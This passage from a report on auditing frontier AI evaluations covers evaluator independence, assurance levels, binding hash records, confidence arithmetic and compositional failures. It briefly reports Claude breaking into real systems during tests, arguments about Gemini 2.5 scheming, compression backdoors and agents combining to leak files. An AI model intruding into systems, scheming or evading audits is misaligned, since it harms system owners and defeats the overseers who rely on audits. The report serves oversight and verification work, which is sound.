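METR's standard policy is not to accept payment from a developer for an independent assessment, but other evaluators do. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025.

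Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may well meet this standard. But a firm can have a conflict of interest without being dependent, because it could still lose valuable business over a harsh audit. A group of evaluators made this point in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess.

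Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR needs developers' cooperation to do its work, and it admits that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. Developers also choose their evaluators, so they might not invite back one with a reputation for being harsh.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and staff would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditors and developers. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want research into ways of paying auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility would be for developers to pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors,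 so that developers don't choose their own.

### Four levels of assurance

Since audits differ so much, their readers need to know how much each one takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; conclusions mainly concern one system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
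| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, though the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Too little for the company to hide any deception that would change the conclusions | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so a developer audited at AAL-2 could be more dangerous than one audited at AAL-1.

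By this description, METR's 2025 review looks like AAL-1, since it relied on Anthropic's checklist answers and compute estimates. The embedded team at Anthropic appears to be a step towards AAL-2. Neither could rule out deliberate deception, because a developer that controls the systems can also control what an embedded team finds. To reach the top levels, auditors would probably need evidence that the developer can't forge, such as attestations from secure hardware or a signed record of the training run. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research on making AAL-3 and AAL-4 practical. They also want the most advanced AI companies to take part in early trials.

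They also recommend that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. For M's 85%, the assumptions might include the version of the weights and the serving software, either of which could change within days.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. She accepts that verification and auditing are valuable but worries that discussing them is premature. Companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor's certificate would then mostly reflect the auditor's opinion, so she wants the evidence itself to be transparent.

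Her objection applies strongly to a claim such as "the risk of sabotage is low". It is much weaker for "M scored 85% on these 500 items", which an auditor can break into six checkable claims. Publishing an assurance level next to a claim like the first could make that claim sound more scientific than it is.

### What the law gives auditors

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. An outside auditor benefits from these powers only if the Commission appoints it. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions.

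American state law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, describe how they used third-party evaluators, and report certain serious incidents to the state. A developer can comply without giving evaluators any access, as long as it discloses that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

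Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. According to The Indian Express, they would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

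For now, the main federal measure on outside audits is voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leading developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what these outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

### One embedded team or many outside auditors?

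Embedded evaluators can find faults that no outsider could, such as the monitoring flaw at OpenAI, which took access to internal code to find. Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

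Outside auditors have less access, but they don't need an invitation, can publish everything, and can repeat one another's work. Outsiders exposed many of the faults in public benchmarks this way, and the researchers who questioned Chatbot Arena's scores didn't need to stay on good terms with every developer.

Having many auditors also increases the chance that somebody notices a fault. Suppose each of ten outside teams has a 10% chance of finding a particular error in M's evaluation. If their chances are independent, at least one team will find it with a probability of

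1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An embedded team with a 50% chance of finding the fault would do worse. But if the fault is that M's developer discarded four bad runs, and the only evidence is in the developer's private logs, no number of outside teams could find it. This matches the experiments on the value of access, where more queries could replace deeper access on only some tasks.

Embedded evaluators should probably handle the narrow factual questions that depend on secret records, such as how many runs took place and which weights customers are using. A developer would have little commercial reason to redact the answers. Several teams should judge overall risk from the same evidence, so that they can challenge each other's mistakes. Where the main concern is keeping the test items and the weights secret, a double-blind evaluation may make it unnecessary to embed anyone.

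AI companies worry that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals, so they may resist admitting several teams. A less burdensome safeguard would be for evaluators to publish a hash commitment to their full, unredacted report on the same day as the public version. The secrets in such reports lose their value as the technology advances, so the developer could eventually release the original. Anyone could then confirm that it is the text the evaluators wrote, and judge whether the redactions had hidden anything the public needed to know.

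## If every component passes its check, can the whole evaluation be trusted?

M's 85% score can be false even if all six component claims behind it pass an auditor's checks. The simplest way this could happen is if the checks examined different versions of the model, the items or the harness.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers combine separate checks using assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of a system gets a contract, which consists of an assumption about what the part receives from the rest of the system and a guarantee about what it does in return. This saves a lot of work because nobody has to analyse the whole system at once. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes the method for systems that contain neural networks and says the main challenge is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees.

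*ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework for systems that include learned parts, counts a contract as met if its assumption implies its guarantee. In logic, that implication is true whenever the assumption is false. Suppose a grader has the contract "if the answer is on the last line, the grader judges it correctly". If M puts its answers on the first line, the grader can mark all of them wrong without breaking the contract. So besides checking each contract, someone has to check that another part of the system makes its assumption true.

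For M's benchmark, the contracts might look like this:

| Check | What the auditor found | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The answer key is sound | The run used these 500 items |
| Harness | It blocks web access | The run used this version and these settings |
| Model | M produced the transcripts | The grader scored these transcripts |
| Grader | It is right on 98% of test answers | M's answers resemble the test answers |
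| Runs | The log shows one run | The developer logged every run |
| Arithmetic | 425 out of 500 is 85% | The item scores come from that run |

Suppose the auditor reviews version 2.0 of the harness in March. In April the developer moves to version 2.1, which lets M search the web, and reruns the benchmark. M scores 85%, but would have scored 79% with the old version. The harness review was accurate, M did produce the transcripts, and the arithmetic is right, but M scored 85% with web access, which the reviewed version did not allow. The same problem arises if the developer changes the weights or replaces 40 of the items between two checks. It can also happen by accident, as when a software change reordered a dataset and left two runs of a HELM benchmark with different test items.

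Assumptions can also fail when a result moves from one organisation to another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a research team played staff at a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published an argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Its threshold for severe harm, over $1 billion by one reading, was also far too high for the fictional company, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team recommends that developers publish "safety application conditions", a list of what has to be true for the safety claim to hold and what the customer must do. Railway and car suppliers already do something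 similar.

### One record for every check

The remedy for changes between checks is a binding record, a signed list of hash commitments that every check has to refer to. For M's benchmark, it could work like this:

1. Before the run, the developer computes fingerprints of the weights, harness, settings and grader. Whoever holds the items computes theirs.
2. Both parties put these fingerprints into one record, along with the rules for excluding items and calculating the score. They sign it and file it in a public log.
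3. The developer runs the benchmark.
4. It then signs a second record with the fingerprints of the 500 transcripts and the item scores. This record includes the fingerprint of the first one, which ties the results to the plan.
5. Each auditor recomputes the fingerprint of whatever file they receive and cites it in their findings.
6. Someone compares the citations. If one doesn't match the record, the auditor has to repeat that check on the right file.

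In the example above, the March review would cite version 2.0's fingerprint, but the record would contain version 2.1's, so the mismatch would be obvious.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of what to record, including the software container, the chip drivers, the program that extracts answers and, if a language model does the grading, that model's version and prompt. It also recommends rejecting any run whose record identifies a file by a movable label such as "main", since the owner can later point the label at a different file.

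Parts of this already exist. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that recomputes a file's fingerprint and compares it with the one in a signed record, as in steps 5 and 6. The prototype is for small training jobs and signs everything with one key held by the platform, so users have to trust the platform. Bicakci proposes that a grant agency sign and publish its record when it adopts a policy, so that the agency can't later redefine which set-up was correct. Reports under *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing agents, are still unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Its designers plan to add fingerprints and signatures.

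Compressed models need extra care because compression completely changes a model's fingerprint. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a signature on a compressed model identifies who published it but doesn't show that it came from the original weights. Someone who added a backdoor during compression could sign the result just as validly. To check the model's origin, a verifier has to repeat the compression and compare fingerprints. With a closed model, only the developer or a secure enclave could do that.

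A record also can't show that the listed files were the ones that ran. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) addresses this by putting the fingerprint of a result into a statement signed by the machine's security chip, so anyone who swaps the result can't reuse the statement. The demonstration identified the model by a label instead of a fingerprint of a real model file, so it tested the procedure more than the security.

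### What a closed developer can supply

A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a large file, so the developer of a closed model can supply most of a binding record without giving away secrets:

| Link | What the developer can supply | What still rests on its word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fingerprint | That these weights produced the answers |
| Items | A fingerprint, if the auditor doesn't hold them | That M didn't train on them |
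| Harness and settings | A fingerprint | That this code ran, and what it does |
| Transcripts | A fingerprint of each, and a random sample to read | That they are genuine |
| Grader | Usually the code itself | That it graded the transcripts the auditor can't read |
| Number of runs | An entry in an outside log for each run | That there were no others |
| Public service | A fingerprint of the weights in use | That customers get those weights |

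An attestation from a secure enclave can confirm which weights and code ran, both in the test and in the public service, so auditors don't have to take the developer's word for it. They still can't use it to check the developer's claims about training data or other runs.

### Adding up the doubts

The binding record adds a seventh component claim to the original six, that all the checks concern the same run. Suppose each of the seven has at most a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most

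7 × 2% = 14%

so the auditor can be at least 86% confident in all seven. To see why, imagine 100 equally likely situations. Each claim is false in at most two of them, so at most 14 contain a false claim. If some of the false claims occur in the same situation, there are fewer than 14. The errors therefore don't have to be independent. If they are, the figure is 0.98⁷ ≈ 86.8%, and if all seven claims always fail together, it is 98%.

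In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this calculation the sum of doubts. They no longer recommend it for general use, because it becomes very pessimistic in large arguments. With 50 claims at 2% doubt each, the total reaches 100%, so the calculation guarantees nothing. It also counts every claim as another possible failure, although some claims support each other. If testing makes an engineer 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis makes them 90% sure of the same thing, the doubts multiply to 5% × 10% = 0.5%, as long as the two methods fail independently.

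M's seven claims don't support each other in this way, because the conclusion needs all of them. An auditor can still do a little better than adding up the doubts by estimating each doubt on the condition that the earlier claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a plan to take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer has to detect the attack (48% confidence), revise its safety case (81%) and remove the system (56%). Adding the doubts gives no guarantee here, because they total more than 100%. But the later estimates are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the three confidence figures can be multiplied, which gives about 22%.

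The 2% figures are judgements. An auditor who wanted 95% confidence in all seven claims would have to reduce the doubt about each one to about 0.7%, and few auditors could defend a number that precise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) repeats a warning from Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work that the absolute values have little significance. The values are more useful for comparing arguments and deciding which claim needs more work.

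### One cause behind several checks

The 86% allows for any pattern of errors, but only if each 2% is right. Suppose four of the checks rely on the developer's logs, and the auditor arrived at 2% for each by assuming that the logs are genuine. If there is a 10% chance that someone edited them, and this would make all four claims false, then each of the four has a

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8%

chance of being wrong. Adding up the seven doubts now gives 53%, which guarantees only 47% confidence. That is too pessimistic, because it counts the same 10% four times. It is better to treat the honesty of the logs as a claim of its own. If they are genuine, the old calculation applies, so the auditor can be at least 0.90 × 0.86 ≈ 77% confident. If a better record cut the chance of edited logs to 1%, the figure would rise to 85%. Doing more checks on the same logs wouldn't help.

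Auditors can share a weakness with each other, or with the system they are auditing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to estimate how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. In one cited study, nine language-model judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. With a ρ of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth less than two independent votes.

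Their protocol, published in September 2026, grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | Its subject | Another team in the same company | A separate firm that the company pays | A third party that appoints and pays it, with enforceable access |
| Which AI components do they share? | Same model and tools | Different model version, some shared tools | Different model family, vendor and tools | None |
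| Who could have altered the evidence? | The audited system | Its operator or provider | Only someone who faked a record before signing it | Only someone who broke the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the audited company's model to read that company's account of events.

If either side withholds its model's lineage, meaning where the model came from and which configuration is running, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise the rule as "unknown is not independent". The rule is harsh for closed models, because an auditor who uses another company's closed model to read M's transcripts gets at most a 1 overall, even if the two models have nothing in common. It still seems sensible, because developers sometimes train on other models' outputs and an outsider can't tell.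 An auditor can largely avoid the problem by having a person or ordinary code repeat the decisive checks.

The grades measure independence, not quality, and Ghanem and Al-Bander haven't tested whether the grades predict how many faults an audit finds. In their mathematical model, an internal team that uses the audited model's family and ordinary logs would report 5.9% of the missed faults in two categories and none in two others. The 5.9% depends on inputs they chose, and other plausible inputs gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%. In the same model, audits with an overall grade of 1 reported between 0% and 51.6% of missed faults, so a report should give all three grades.

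They also separate who could have altered a record from what the record covers. A company that applied the protocol to its own archive of web pages had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have saved only part of each page. Most of those files ended exactly at the software's size limit. A cut-off page or transcript still has a valid fingerprint, so each record should state whether it is complete, which runs it came from and what the developer left out.

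### Faults of interaction

Two components can each work as they should and still fail together. For example, the cybersecurity benchmark cut off answers at the first line break, so a model that started with a line break, which is not a fault in itself, ended up with empty answers. Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats this point.

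*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often individually safe updates combine to create a safety failure when an agent's harness updates its own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the agent's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Either is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

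They tested pairs of updates on the model Qwen3-32B, keeping only pairs where the original harness and each update alone were safe and still did the task. On AgentDojo, a security benchmark, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) became unsafe when combined. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were safe alone and in every pair but unsafe when all three were combined. These results show that approving each update separately isn't enough to ensure that the combination is safe. However, the rates vary too much between benchmarks to say how common such faults are in general, and these are safety failures, not scoring errors.

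Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With ten versions each of three components, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations of two or three, and one more version of any component adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks only the combinations active in the current run. With the monitor, failure rates were at most 1.27%.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, can sometimes reach it together. For example, one agent might be able to read private files and the other to send email, so together they could leak the files. The paper concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole. That is right if nobody examines how the parts affect each other. The assumptions in assume-guarantee reasoning are meant to cover those effects,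 but auditors can't write down an assumption they haven't thought of.

### Abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They describe four forms:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known model while a riskier one is in use internally.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the system prompt after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
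- Each component is safe, but the system built from them isn't.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the weights aren't.

They therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole. Their objection is strong against inferring from component checks that a company is safe, but weaker against checking a claim like "M scored 85% on these 500 items", which doesn't cover the company's other models or its servers. Configuration changes and interactions between parts can still make that narrower claim false.

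Industries such as aerospace have special audits for how parts fit together. Davis, Martin and Moon looked for comparable audits of AI in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review published in August 2026. The paper opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review and hadn't trained pilots to handle the resulting errors. For the review, the researchers searched six databases, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how AI systems connect to other components, systems or their surroundings.

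Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, the documents assessed 33 qualities, but only three were specific to integration, and each of those three appeared in about a tenth of the documents or fewer. One was compatibility, meaning whether connected parts work together. Some audits that claimed to cover a system measured only the model's accuracy. Nearly three-quarters used internal auditors, and Davis and colleagues found that access to information strongly influenced how people designed their audits. The search was in November 2024, so the review offers little evidence about the recent audits of OpenAI and Anthropic.

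### When to test the whole pipeline

Separate checks show which part is at fault, and most of them don't need access to M. If the developer updates the grader, the auditor needs to repeat only the grader check and any check that assumed the old version. A rerun of the whole benchmark has none of these advantages. Even with all 500 items, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and it would reproduce any mistakes in the answer key.

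But a list of six passed checks can look more reassuring than it should, especially to readers who don't see the assumptions. Davis and colleagues note that aerospace auditors look for system-level faults with system-level tests. An end-to-end test is therefore necessary when the auditor has never seen the parts run together, or when M uses tools and memory over many steps, which gives the parts more ways to interact. If the developer wants to make a claim about its public product, the test has to include the product's filters and tools. An end-to-end test adds much less for a multiple-choice benchmark with a complete binding record, if the auditor can regrade every transcript.

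In a simpler version of the test, the auditor replaces M in the harness with a small program that gives 300 right answers, 150 wrong ones and 50 blanks. The pipeline should report 60%. If it reports 66.7%, it is dropping the blanks. This test wouldn't reveal a fault that depends on how M writes its answers, such as the line-break problem, so the auditor should also trace a few dozen of M's own answers from the prompt to the final score.
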